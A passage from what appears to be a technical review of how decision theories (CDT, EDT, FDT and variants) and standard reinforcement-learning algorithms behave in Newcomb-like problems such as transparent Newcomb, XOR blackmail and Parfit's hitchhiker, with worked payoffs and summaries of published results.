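In transparent Newcomb, the learner can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it forecasts that the learner would take only that box upon seeing it full. MacDermott and colleagues explain that if the predictor instead forecast how many boxes the learner would take, some learners would be impossible to predict accurately. For example, a learner whose rule was to take both boxes if the second was full and one if it was empty would always do the opposite of the forecast. Forecasting the response to a full box avoids this problem, because that response is part of the learner's rule and does not depend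 on what the predictor does.

Suppose the learner sees a full box. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since the million is in plain view and the other $1,000 is extra. FDT compares rules without updating on the sight of the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

- take one box if the second is full, and both if it is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
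- always take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000 behind. We can write the problem as a Newcomblike decision process in which the policy matters only at the first step. The learner moves from a starting state to "full" with probability 0.99 if its policy takes one box there, and with probability 0.01 if it takes both.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described an early version of the problem in 1978 and thought it absurd to leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem has the same structure as a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a stranded hitchhiker in the desert and offers a lift only if she expects the hitchhiker to pay her $1,000 in the city. CDT and EDT recommend not paying after arrival, although many people think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky adds that a real driver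 would judge by blushes and tone of voice, which may depend on how the hitchhiker reasons as well as on what the hitchhiker will do. In a realistic version, the driver's offer may therefore depend partly on the hitchhiker's algorithm.

XOR blackmail takes its name from the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The learner has heard a rumor that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and sends the learner a letter if exactly one of these statements holds:

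- there are no termites, and the learner will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter
- there are termites, and the learner will not pay

Once the letter has arrived, paying implies that there are no termites and refusing implies that there are. EDT recommends paying, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, since paying does not get rid of termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because a rule of refusing costs less on average. If the chance of termites is q, that rule costs q × $1,000,000 on average. A rule of paying costs (1 − q) × $1,000 more, because a learner that would pay gets the letter whenever its house is free of termites.

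Only EDT recommends paying, so XOR blackmail separates EDT from the other theories, as the smoking lesion was supposed to do. The tickle defense does not change this because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an EDT agent pays even if it knows its own mind perfectly, unless it is certain that it will not pay. Random exploration that the predictor could not foresee might still remove the disagreement, as in Newcomb's problem, but the letter would then sometimes be false.

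In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the learner and an exact copy of it, in separate rooms, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, because it earns an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. EDT and FDT recommend cooperating, because the copy will do the same. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy in place of the predictor.

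| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent Newcomb, box full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Newcomb's problem and transparent Newcomb together distinguish the three theories if we know the learner's beliefs and values. CDT takes two boxes in both, EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and two in the transparent version, and FDT takes one box in both. XOR blackmail could replace either problem. The twin dilemma could replace only Newcomb's problem, because it too separates only CDT from the other two theories.

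Transparent Newcomb rarely tests a learner that would take both boxes when the box is full. The theories disagree only about that case, and such a learner encounters it in only about one trial in a hundred. In the other trials it finds the box empty and takes both, as all three theories recommend. An observer could infer from the empty boxes that the learner would have taken both had the box been full, but that inference would rely on the predictor's knowledge of the learner and not on the learner's choices. Filling the box every time would not help, because its contents would no longer depend on the learner's policy, and a learner that knew this would take both boxes under any of the theories.

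Looking only at the full boxes can also mislead. In Gibbard and Harper's story, which Yudkowsky quotes, 10,000 of a million subjects find $1 million in the box, and only 100 of them also take the $1,000. An observer who studied just those 10,000 would conclude that 99% of people leave the $1,000 behind. But the very accurate predictor had left the box empty for the other 990,000 subjects because it expected them to take the $1,000.

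Everitt and colleagues describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the learner may look into the opaque box before choosing. CDT is indifferent to looking because it recommends taking both boxes either way. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box without looking, because a learner that looked would then take both and could expect much less money. Paying the learner $10 to look could make this one problem separate all three theories. CDT would recommend looking and taking both boxes, while EDT would recommend turning down the $10 and taking only the opaque box. FDT would recommend looking and then taking only the opaque box if it was full, provided that the predictor had forecast how the learner would respond to a full box.

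### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making, divides environments differently. It represents uncertainty with sets of probability distributions, and rates a policy by its worst expected result over the set. A hypothesis gives the sequences of actions and observations that each policy might produce. There are three classes of hypothesis, which differ in what the environment settles before the learner acts:

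| Class | What the environment settles in advance | How the policy can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | How it will answer each possible action | Only through the actions taken |
| Pseudocausal | A "destiny", meaning a complete history of actions and observations | By ruling out destinies that contain actions the policy would not take |
| Acausal | A destiny paired with a policy | In any way at all |

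"Causal" here describes a pattern of outcomes, not its physical causes. Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor is in the causal class because $1,000,000 always follows taking one box and $1,000 always follows taking both.

XOR blackmail does not fit the causal class, because in that class what the learner would do on reading the letter cannot affect whether it arrives. The letter could then be true whatever the learner did next only if refusing to pay caused termites, but the chance of termites is the same for every policy.

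The pseudocausal class can represent XOR blackmail. If there are termites, the destinies are "letter, refuse" and "no letter". If there are none, they are "letter, pay" and "no letter". The theory assigns the highest possible utility to contradicting one's destiny, so a learner that judges by the worst case can disregard any destiny its policy contradicts. A policy of refusing contradicts "letter, pay", so the learner loses nothing when there are no termites. A policy of paying allows that destiny, which costs $1,000. The hypothesis also allows some histories that the real blackmailer would not, such as one in which a learner that would refuse has termites but gets no letter. These histories do not change the worst case for either policy, so refusing correctly comes out better.

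Transparent Newcomb requires the acausal class of hypotheses. With an infallible predictor, the possible histories are "full, take one", "empty, take one" and "empty, take both". Suppose the learner's policy is to take one box if the second box is full and both if it is empty. This policy is consistent with "empty, take both", so a pseudocausal hypothesis allows the learner to find an empty box, although the real predictor would have filled it. The policy's worst case is then $1,000, the same as for a learner that always takes both. To exclude the empty box, the hypothesis has to depend on how the learner would respond to a full box, and the history "empty, take both" does not contain that response.

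In both XOR blackmail and transparent Newcomb, what happens depends on what a learner would do after an observation it may never receive. A learner limited to pseudocausal hypotheses could represent only XOR blackmail correctly. In transparent Newcomb, it would see no advantage in leaving the $1,000. An observer who saw it take both boxes might conclude that it did not follow FDT, when it took them because of the limit on the hypotheses it could consider.

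### A longer list of candidates

The four problems distinguish CDT, EDT and FDT, but a learner might follow some other theory. FDT differs from CDT both in being updateless and in intervening on a logical fact. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two features, and also consider an updateless EDT, to get three more theories:

| Theory | Formula | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
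| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(D̃ = d̃)], physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | E[U \| D̃ = d̃] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | E[U \| do(D = d), Obs = obs], logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT gives the same answers as FDT in both box problems. The predictor examines the learner's rule, so the rule is a physical cause of the prediction, and intervening on the rule changes what is in the box. Updateless CDT also agrees with FDT about XOR blackmail, since the rule affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites.

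Updateless CDT and FDT disagree only in the twin dilemma. MacDermott and colleagues suppose that the learner and its twin have identical source code, which a computer compiles separately into a policy for each. A physical intervention on the learner's policy changes the result of one compilation but not the twin's policy, so updateless CDT recommends defecting. A logical intervention changes the result wherever the code is compiled, so FDT recommends cooperating. The test therefore needs two separately produced policies. If a single stored policy controlled both players, changing it would physically change both moves, and updateless CDT would also recommend cooperating.

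Updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all four problems. MacDermott and colleagues think the two disagree only in problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateful FDT matches EDT in the table above, but MacDermott and colleagues expect those two to disagree about XOR blackmail. They call this intuitive and do not work through the case.

According to Yudkowsky, Nozick thought a prudent chooser should take a weighted average of each option's evidential and causal expected utilities. In Newcomb's problem, EDT favors one box by $979,000 and CDT favors two boxes by $1,000. A chooser who uses this average therefore takes one box if EDT's weight is more than about 0.1%. With a weight slightly above that, the chooser agrees with EDT in all four problems.

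We could learn more by changing the stakes. Suppose the transparent box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem held $500,000. EDT would still favor taking one box, by $480,000, but CDT would now favor taking both by $500,000. An evenly weighted mixture of the two theories would therefore take both boxes, while a learner following EDT would take one.

In tasks with several steps, a learner might follow either of two versions of EDT that Everitt and colleagues distinguish. The action version conditions only on the next action, while the policy version conditions on the whole plan. The two give the same answer in a one-step problem, so it cannot separate them. CDT has no such split, because intervening on future actions gives the learner no evidence about the hidden state.

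Everitt and colleagues separate the two versions of EDT with an imagined parasite that causes unpleasant symptoms and makes people fond of cats. The learner first decides whether to pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it skips the doctor, it may later meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it. Under the policy version of EDT, the learner's policy of not petting kittens is evidence from the start that it has no parasite, so this version recommends skipping the doctor. Under the action version, the learner gets this evidence only if it meets a kitten, so this version recommends seeing the doctor. Neither version recommends petting the kitten, whereas CDT recommends both seeing the doctor and petting it. The problem is similar to the smoking lesion, so a learner that knew its own inclinations well might not show the difference.

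In another of their examples, the learner may pay $300,000 before Newcomb's problem begins to sign a contract that charges it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. CDT recommends signing, provided that the prediction comes afterwards, because the contract makes one-boxing the better choice and so causes the predictor to fill the box. Both versions of EDT recommend taking one box without signing. The learner takes one box under either theory, so an observer can tell them apart only by also recording whether it signed.

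A set of tests therefore sorts theories into groups that give the same answers, and separates only the theories its designer had in mind. If a learner takes one box in both Newcomb's problem and transparent Newcomb, we can rule out CDT and EDT, given its beliefs and values. But FDT, updateless CDT and updateless EDT all remain, along with any theory not yet proposed that gives the same two answers.

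### Environments that respond to the algorithm

An environment can pay learners differently according to their decision theory without making them choose differently, so their behavior would not show which theory they follow. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor that inspects each agent and leaves the opaque box empty if the agent follows some theory Q, and fills it otherwise. The contents do not depend on the agent's choice in any way, so every agent should take both boxes, including followers of Q.

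An observer could learn from the payoffs which agents follow Q, but only because the predictor had already found out. If the predictor found out by reading the code, the evidence came from the code and not from behavior. If it found out by watching the agent in other problems, the observer could have watched the agent in those problems too, and would face the same ambiguities in interpreting its behavior.

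Making the best action depend on the algorithm does not help either. Suppose an environment pays learners that follow EDT for pressing the left button, pays all other learners for pressing the right button, and tells each learner which button will earn it money. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend pressing the button that pays. Pressing the left button therefore shows only that the environment classified the learner as following EDT, and a CDT learner misclassified in this way would press it too.

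Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such problems when they compare how well the theories perform. Informally, they call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem, but they admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. In one of their examples, a game punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, an agent that follows FDT. The punishment depends only on actions, yet Fiona always loses while agents that follow CDT or EDT may win. An experimenter could build such a game by accident, for instance by training an opponent against one learner and then using it to test others. Differences in the scores might then reflect which learner the opponent had trained against rather than how any of them makes decisions.

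## What standard learning algorithms do when the environment responds to their policy

People who build learners choose a rule for updating estimates from rewards, and rarely choose a decision theory. What the learner does in Newcomb's problem depends on that rule and on how the predictor works. Bell and colleagues studied value-based learning, the most common family of such rules, in Newcomblike decision processes, where rewards and transitions may depend on the policy. If a value-based learner settles on a policy in their version of Newcomb's problem, it takes both boxes, but the same algorithm learns to take one box when the predictor is slightly different.

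### How Q-learning works

A value-based learner stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The number is its estimate of the discounted reward it will collect from then on if it takes a in s. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, repeats four steps:

1. Observe the state s and choose an action a, usually the one with the highest Q-value.
2. Receive a reward r and observe the next state s′.
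3. Calculate a target, which is r plus the discounted Q-value of the best-looking action in s′.
4. Move Q(s, a) part of the way toward the target.

```
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
```

Here γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. In a bandit, which is a task with one state and one decision at a time, we can set γ to 0. If α is 0.1 and the Q-value for taking two boxes is 8, then a learner that takes two boxes and gets 15 updates that Q-value to 8 + 0.1 × (15 − 8) = 8.7. The Q-value for taking one box doesn't change. The rule uses the action and what followed it, but not the policy the learner was following.

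A similar method called SARSA differs only in step 3, where it uses the action the learner actually takes next instead of the one that looks best. In a bandit with γ = 0, the two methods are identical.

Step 1 also comes in several forms. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks a different one at random. A softmax learner takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. It chooses almost evenly at high temperatures and concentrates on the action with the highest Q-value as the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues usually let ε or τ shrink toward zero over time.

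### Where a value-based learner can settle

As before, p is the probability that the policy takes one box in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. Taking one box gives an average reward of 10p, and taking two gives 5 + 10p. The policy's overall average reward is 5 + 5p.

Suppose a Q-learner settled at p = 0.8. Its Q-values would approach 8 for one box and 13 for two. A learner that increasingly takes the action with the highest Q-value would then take two boxes more often, so it could not stay at 0.8. The same is true for any p above zero, because taking two boxes always pays 5 more. At p = 0, taking two boxes pays 5 and an exploratory choice of one box pays nothing, so the learner stays there. It earns 5 a round, although always taking one box would earn 10.

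Two-boxing is the only *ratifiable* policy here, meaning the only policy whose every chosen action is optimal on the assumption that the learner is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to one that is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. They make two assumptions:

- The learner is greedy in the limit. The probability that it takes an action whose Q-value is almost the highest approaches 1.
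- Its Q-values are accurate in the limit. If the policy converges, the Q-values converge to the true expected rewards under that policy.

Q-learning and SARSA satisfy the second assumption if they store their Q-values in a table, try every action in every state infinitely often and use suitable learning rates. The environment must also be continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly.

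Exploration matters because a learner that stops trying an action may never learn its reward. Suppose a learner takes one box a few times early on, gets a reward of 10 each time and never tries two boxes. If its Q-value for two boxes started at zero, it will keep taking one box forever. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove a weaker result that requires accurate Q-values only for actions taken infinitely often. All the actions that the final policy takes with positive probability must then have the same expected reward, but actions it never takes may have higher ones. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. An observer who sees a Q-learner take one box would therefore want to know how much it has explored.

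The term "ratifiable" comes from philosophy. Roughly, ratificationists think that a rational decision must lead to acts that still look best assuming the decision has been made. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. Philosophers still argue over whether rationality requires ratifiable decisions. If a Q-learner's policy converges, it is ratifiable because of how the learner averages its rewards.

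A ratifiable policy may be the best one, as in Death in Damascus. In Bell and colleagues' version, the reward is 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and fleeing carries no penalty. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the learner does. If the learner stays in Damascus with probability d, the expected reward is 10(1 − d) for staying and 10d for fleeing to Aleppo. These are equal only at d = 1/2, so that is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, because the average reward, 20d(1 − d), is highest there.

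A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent who draws an action from the learner's own policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If the learner chooses A with probability p, the expected reward is 2p for A and 1 − p for B. The ratifiable policies are always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A with probability 1/3. A Q-learner that settled on B would get half as much reward as one that settled on A, even though both use the same algorithm.

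Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one ratifiable policy. Without continuity, there may be none. Suppose Death goes to whichever of two cities the learner is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if both are equally likely. Whatever the policy, one city is then safe, so a ratifiable policy would have to go there every time, but then Death would go there too.

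Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies what can replace a single stable policy in such cases. A learner could draw one of several policies at random before each episode, and the environment would respond to that policy. In the example just given, the learner could draw either a policy that stays with probability 0.5 or one that stays with probability 0.49. Death would be in Damascus half the time and in Aleppo the other half. The learner would earn 4.95 on average, and no fixed policy could earn more than 5 against the same pattern of Death's locations, so the mixture is almost stable. Mixing does not make one-boxing stable in the Newcomb bandit, because switching to two boxes pays 5 more against every policy in the mixture.

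### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the ratifiable policy is to choose evenly between the two cities, but an ε-greedy learner with a small ε always strongly favors one. While it favors Damascus, Death is usually there, so going to Aleppo gives a higher reward. After it switches to Aleppo, Death is usually there instead, and Damascus gives the higher reward. If the learner explores forever, its policy never converges.

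A softmax learner can choose the two cities equally often, and Bell and colleagues simulated one in an asymmetric version of the problem, where meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5. The only ratifiable policy in this version is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. It is also the best policy, earning about 6.7, while always going to Aleppo earns 5. They lowered the temperature as n^(−k), where n is the number of rounds so far, and ran the learner at least 20,000 times for each value of k they tested. They counted a run as successful if the Q-value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. The learner reliably reached the ratifiable policy when the temperature fell slowly enough, and the curve of success rates had a clear kink at k = 0.5.

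Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues showed this with a three-action bandit called the Repellor Problem. Each action's reward is the probability of the next action in a cycle, plus a bonus when all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The bonus increases with the action's own probability. The only ratifiable policy is choosing all three actions with equal probability. Near that policy, an action that the learner takes slightly more often than the others also has a slightly higher reward, so the learner takes it even more often. Bell and colleagues plotted how a softmax learner's policy would change on average from each starting point, and the plot shows that policies near the ratifiable one move away from it.

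Under certain assumptions, the policy in the Repellor Problem almost surely never converges. The proof assumes that the learner explores infinitely often and uses the same learning rate for every action. It also assumes that whenever two actions' probabilities both approach positive values, the difference between those probabilities becomes arbitrarily large relative to the difference between the actions' Q-values. Softmax learners satisfy this last condition as their temperature approaches zero.

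A less artificial example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picks each move as often as the learner does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A softmax learner and an ε-greedy learner, run five times each, kept shifting their choices. The ε-greedy learner went through increasingly long phases of favoring different moves. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither learner can settle in this game but have not proved it.

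The share of rounds in which the learner takes each action might settle even if the policy never does. Bell and colleagues prove that if two actions in a bandit both keep a positive share in the long run, always taking one must pay as much as always taking the other. The proof assumes that the probability of taking the action with the highest Q-value approaches 1. Always staying and always fleeing both pay 0 because Death can predict them, so a learner may split its time between them. In the Newcomb bandit, always taking one box pays 10 and always taking two pays 5, which rules out a lasting split.

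The condition does not rule out a learner that takes one box almost every time without ever settling. Suppose an ε-greedy learner uses the average of its past rewards as its Q-values, rarely explores and currently favors one box. One box pays about 10 and an exploratory choice of two boxes pays about 15, so the average for two boxes eventually rises above 10 and the learner switches. Two boxes now pay about 5, which pulls their average below 10 within a few rounds, and the learner switches back. It hardly ever takes one box during these short spells, so its average for one box stays near 10 even though one box now pays almost nothing. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. If the same learner had started out favoring two boxes, it would have earned 5 from them and almost nothing from exploring, so it would have kept favoring two boxes. An observer could therefore see mostly one-boxing or mostly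 two-boxing from the same algorithm, depending on how it started.

### Policy gradients and search over whole policies

Many modern learners store a policy directly and adjust its probabilities. The usual method, the score-function policy gradient, multiplies each reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with the policy's settings. Actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Bell and colleagues left policy gradients to later research, but we can work out what the method does with their payoffs. If the policy's only setting is p, the multiplier is 1/p when the learner takes one box and −1/(1 − p) when it takes two. The average update is:

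```
p × 10p × (1/p) − (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) × 1/(1 − p) = 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5
```

The method therefore lowers p until the learner always takes two boxes, even though the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which has a slope of +5. Raising p also fills the box more often, which adds 10 to the slope. The method leaves this effect out because it treats the payoff of each action as fixed.

A learner could avoid the error by comparing whole policies. If it used p = 0.5 for many rounds, it would earn 7.5 on average, and if it then used p = 0.6, it would earn 8. It could then estimate the slope as 0.5/0.1 = 5, raise p, and end up always taking one box.

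Researchers in performative reinforcement learning study the same contrast in settings where deploying a policy changes the environment, as when people change how they use a recommender system in response to its recommendations. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of policy. A performatively stable policy is optimal in the environment it brings about, and corresponds to a ratifiable policy. A performatively optimal policy earns the most once we count its effect on the environment, and corresponds to the ex ante optimal policy, which has the highest expected utility as judged before the problem begins. In the Newcomb bandit, two-boxing is performatively stable and one-boxing is performatively optimal.

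Mandal connects stability to the policy gradient. The score-function method calculates this gradient with the environment held fixed, and the policies that the resulting gradient cannot improve are exactly the "locally stable" ones. Mandal gives an algorithm that produces a mixture of policies approaching local stability, however abruptly the environment responds. But local stability gives little weight to states that the learner's policies rarely visit. In one of Mandal's examples with several states, a locally stable mixture exists, yet for every mixture some other policy would do substantially better in the same environments.

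Most algorithms in this field search for stable policies. They typically retrain repeatedly, each time finding the best policy for the environment that the last policy produced. In the Newcomb bandit, one round of retraining leads to two-boxing, and further rounds change nothing. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the optimal policy instead. It estimates the slope of the total return by trying slightly different policies, much like the comparison of p = 0.5 with p = 0.6.

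The coordination game shows why such a search needs further conditions. A policy that chooses A with probability p earns 2p² + (1 − p)², which has a slope of 6p − 2. A search that starts below p = 1/3 therefore moves toward always choosing B and stays there, although always choosing A would earn twice as much. Chen and Huang handle this by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. If the bonus here is 1.5 times the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness), the combined reward has a single peak at about p = 0.91. The search finds that peak from any starting point, but the resulting policy chooses B about 9% of the time.

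The guarantee requires that the bonus be large enough relative to how strongly the environment reacts to the policy, that the environment react smoothly, and that every policy visit every state often enough.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an infra-Bayesian agent, which rates policies by their worst expected result, and tested it on Newcomb's problem. In their version, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy r, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2r − 1) + (1 − r). The agent takes one box when r is above 0.55 and both boxes when it is below.

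That threshold follows from the total return, which has a slope of 10(2r − 1) − 1. For any given policy, taking two boxes still pays $1 more than taking one, so a Q-learner could only settle on two boxes, however accurate the predictor is. The agent does better because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it can calculate the value of each policy on a list and pick the best. They point out that it learns nothing in this problem. Because it is certain of the set-up, its worst-case expected value is the same as its ordinary expected value. The experiment therefore shows what an agent does if it already knows how outcomes depend on its policy, while Bell and colleagues' results concern learners that have only their rewards to learn from.

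### A predictor that foresees the action

The result is different if the predictor can foresee which action the learner will draw from its policy, as it could with the seed of the learner's random number generator. With everything else unchanged, one box always pays 10 and two boxes always pay 5. Given the action, the payoffs no longer depend on p, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process. A Q-learner that keeps exploring learns Q-values of 10 and 5 and takes one box. The average policy-gradient update is now 10 − 5 = +5, so policy gradient also ends at one-boxing.

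A policy that takes one box with probability p still gets an average reward of 5 + 5p, so someone who saw only each policy's average reward could not tell the two predictors apart. But when the policy is held fixed, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one with the first predictor and 5 less with the second.

If the predictor forecasts the drawn action with accuracy r, one box pays 10r and two boxes pay 10(1 − r) + 5, so one box is better when r is above 0.75. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) simulated a problem with the same threshold. An underwater robot decides whether to repair an oil leak, and repairing corresponds to taking one box. Repairing costs $2,000 if the predictor forecast a repair and $4,000 if it did not. Not repairing costs $1,000 less in each case. They ran a SARSA learner for 10,000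 rounds, 50 times at each accuracy. It learned to repair when the predictor was very accurate and not to repair when the predictor was usually wrong. Near 0.75 it chose roughly at random.

Their simulation is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem, because a fixed accuracy makes the average reward depend only on the action. The action that corresponds to one-boxing is then ratifiable whenever the accuracy is above 0.75.

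### Does repeating what worked lead to EDT?

The psychological "law of effect" amounts to repeating actions that have led to good results. Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that a learner following this rule in a series of similar Newcomblike problems behaves as EDT recommends. Q-learning also favors actions that have been followed by high rewards, yet in Bell and colleagues' bandit it can settle only on taking both boxes. Whether these results conflict depends on which past rounds the learner compares.

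Suppose that a learner has played 100 rounds with p = 0.9 and 100 rounds with p = 0.1, and the predictor knows p but cannot foresee the draws. The learner's records would look like this on average:

| | Rounds with p = 0.9 | Rounds with p = 0.1 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 90 rounds, average 9 | 10 rounds, average 1 | average 8.2 |
| Took two boxes | 10 rounds, average 14 | 90 rounds, average 6 | average 6.8 |

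Two-boxing paid 5 more than one-boxing in each period, but one-boxing paid more over all the rounds combined. A learner that pools its whole history would conclude that one-boxing has worked better. EDT also recommends one-boxing to an agent that does not know which of the two policies it is following.

The pooled advantage of one box disappears if the learner acts on it. If the learner keeps p at 0.9 from then on, the average for two boxes catches up after about 390 more rounds, because a growing share of its two-box rounds comes from a period when the box was usually full. If it eventually settles on one policy, its recent rewards reflect what each action pays under that policy, and two boxes pay more. EDT also recommends two boxes to an agent that knows p.

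Bell and colleagues also attribute the difference to what the learners assign values to. Earlier researchers, including Oesterheld, usually considered learners that assign values to policies, or more generally to whatever the learner chooses. Such learners come to choose the option with the highest evidential expected utility. The learners in Bell and colleagues' theorems choose policies but assign values to actions. In the Newcomb bandit, a learner that assigned values to policies would find an average reward of 10 for "always take one box" and 5 for "always take two". If the predictor foresees each action, the distinction no longer matters, because one-boxing has the higher average reward whether the learner values policies or actions.

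*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) proposes a different test based on whether the learner gets counterfactual information. In Casper's view, a learner that sees only the rewards of the actions it took will move toward EDT and take one box, while a learner that also finds out or imagines the reward for the other action will move toward CDT and take both boxes.

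The claim about counterfactual information holds with either predictor. A learner that takes one box and finds $10 would see that both boxes held $15, and one that takes two boxes and finds $5 would see that the opaque box was empty, so taking two boxes looks better by $5 every time. Casper's claim about learners that see only their own rewards needs a further assumption, such as that the predictor foresees the action. Q-learning uses no counterfactual information, but it can still settle on two boxes if the predictor knows only p.

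Running a learner with each of the two predictors therefore gives more information than running it with either one:

| Learning method | Predictor knows only p | Predictor foresees the action | Theory that makes the same choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, if it settles | Two boxes | One box | EDT, if the agent knows p |
| Score-function policy gradient | Two boxes | One box | EDT, if the agent knows p |
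| Learning from counterfactual rewards too | Two boxes | Two boxes | CDT |
| Search on total return | One box | One box | FDT |

Q-learning might be called a CDT algorithm if tested only with the first predictor, or an EDT algorithm if tested only with the second. EDT fits both results if we suppose that the agent knows its own policy, and CDT fits both if we suppose that the agent believes its action causes the second predictor's prediction. FDT does not fit the first result for an agent that understands the set-up and wants the money. But a Q-learner has only a table of averages and no beliefs about predictors or causes, so the observer has supplied any beliefs in these comparisons.

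### Rewards that came before the choice

Casper also distinguishes "updateful" learners, which evaluate an action only by the rewards that follow it, from "updateless" ones, which also count earlier rewards. Q-learning and SARSA are updateful because a Q-value covers only present and future rewards. In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a Q-learner that saw 10 in one box and 5 in the other would learn that taking both yields a reward of 15. The usual policy gradient is updateful too, but Casper suggests that one that used the whole episode's rewards would learn a form of updateless behavior.

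Parfit's hitchhiker, who gets a lift only if the driver expects payment in the city, is a good test because the rescue comes before the payment. Let the rescue be worth 10 and the payment cost 1, and let c be the probability that the learner would pay once in the city. These are the average policy-gradient updates to c:

| | Driver foresees what the learner would draw | Driver gives the lift with probability c |
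|---|---|---|
| Using only rewards after the choice | −1 | −c |
| Using the whole episode's rewards | +9 | −c |

If the driver foresees the draw, the learner reaches the city only when it is going to pay. Each payment then comes with a total reward of 9, so a learner that counts rewards from the whole episode learns to pay. If the driver knows only c, the learner draws its action after reaching the city, so it has been rescued whether it pays or refuses. Refusing earns 10 in total and paying earns 9, so the learner moves toward refusing even though it counts every reward.

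A policy that pays with probability c earns c × (10 − c) on average with this second driver, so always paying would be best. Casper's suggestion therefore works when the driver can foresee the draw, but otherwise the learner must also account for how its policy affects the chance of a lift. Searching for the policy with the highest total return would do this.

### When an overseer assigns the rewards

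All these examples assume that the reward is the money in the boxes. Oesterheld instead considers an agent whose reward is a score from an overseer, who might be a person or software. The overseer estimates how much utility the agent's action produced, so the overseer also needs a way to calculate expected utility. Oesterheld assumes that the agent faces a single decision and already has its beliefs, and that the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

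In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, if the overseer sees how much money the agent received, the action gives the overseer no further information, and the score is the same whichever decision theory the overseer uses. The agent's own theory then determines its choice. A CDT agent takes both boxes, and an EDT agent takes one.

Suppose instead that someone invests the money out of sight, so that the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An overseer who conditions on the action, as EDT does, scores one box at 900,000 and two boxes at 101,000. An overseer who intervenes on the action, as CDT does, scores two boxes 1,000 higher than one. The agent's action is connected to its score only by causing it, so CDT and EDT agents both choose whichever action the overseer scores higher.

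Oesterheld does not model learning, but the same result holds for a Q-learner if the overseer gives each action a fixed score. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem, and with enough exploration it learns to choose the action with the higher score. Its behavior would match the overseer's decision theory, even if the predictor knew only p and the learner would have settled on taking both boxes if its reward had been the money.

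Under both CDT and EDT, once the agent has acted, conditioning on its action gives the best estimate of how much money it received. But if the overseer uses that estimate as the score, the agent will learn to take one box, which an overseer who accepts CDT considers a mistake. To train the agent to take two boxes, the overseer has to score it using a less accurate estimate of what it earned.

Designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should therefore have the overseer assign the score before seeing any results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer sees both the action and some of its results, designers may need to ensure that the agent and the overseer use the same theory.

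## Causal reasoners who think they may be the prediction

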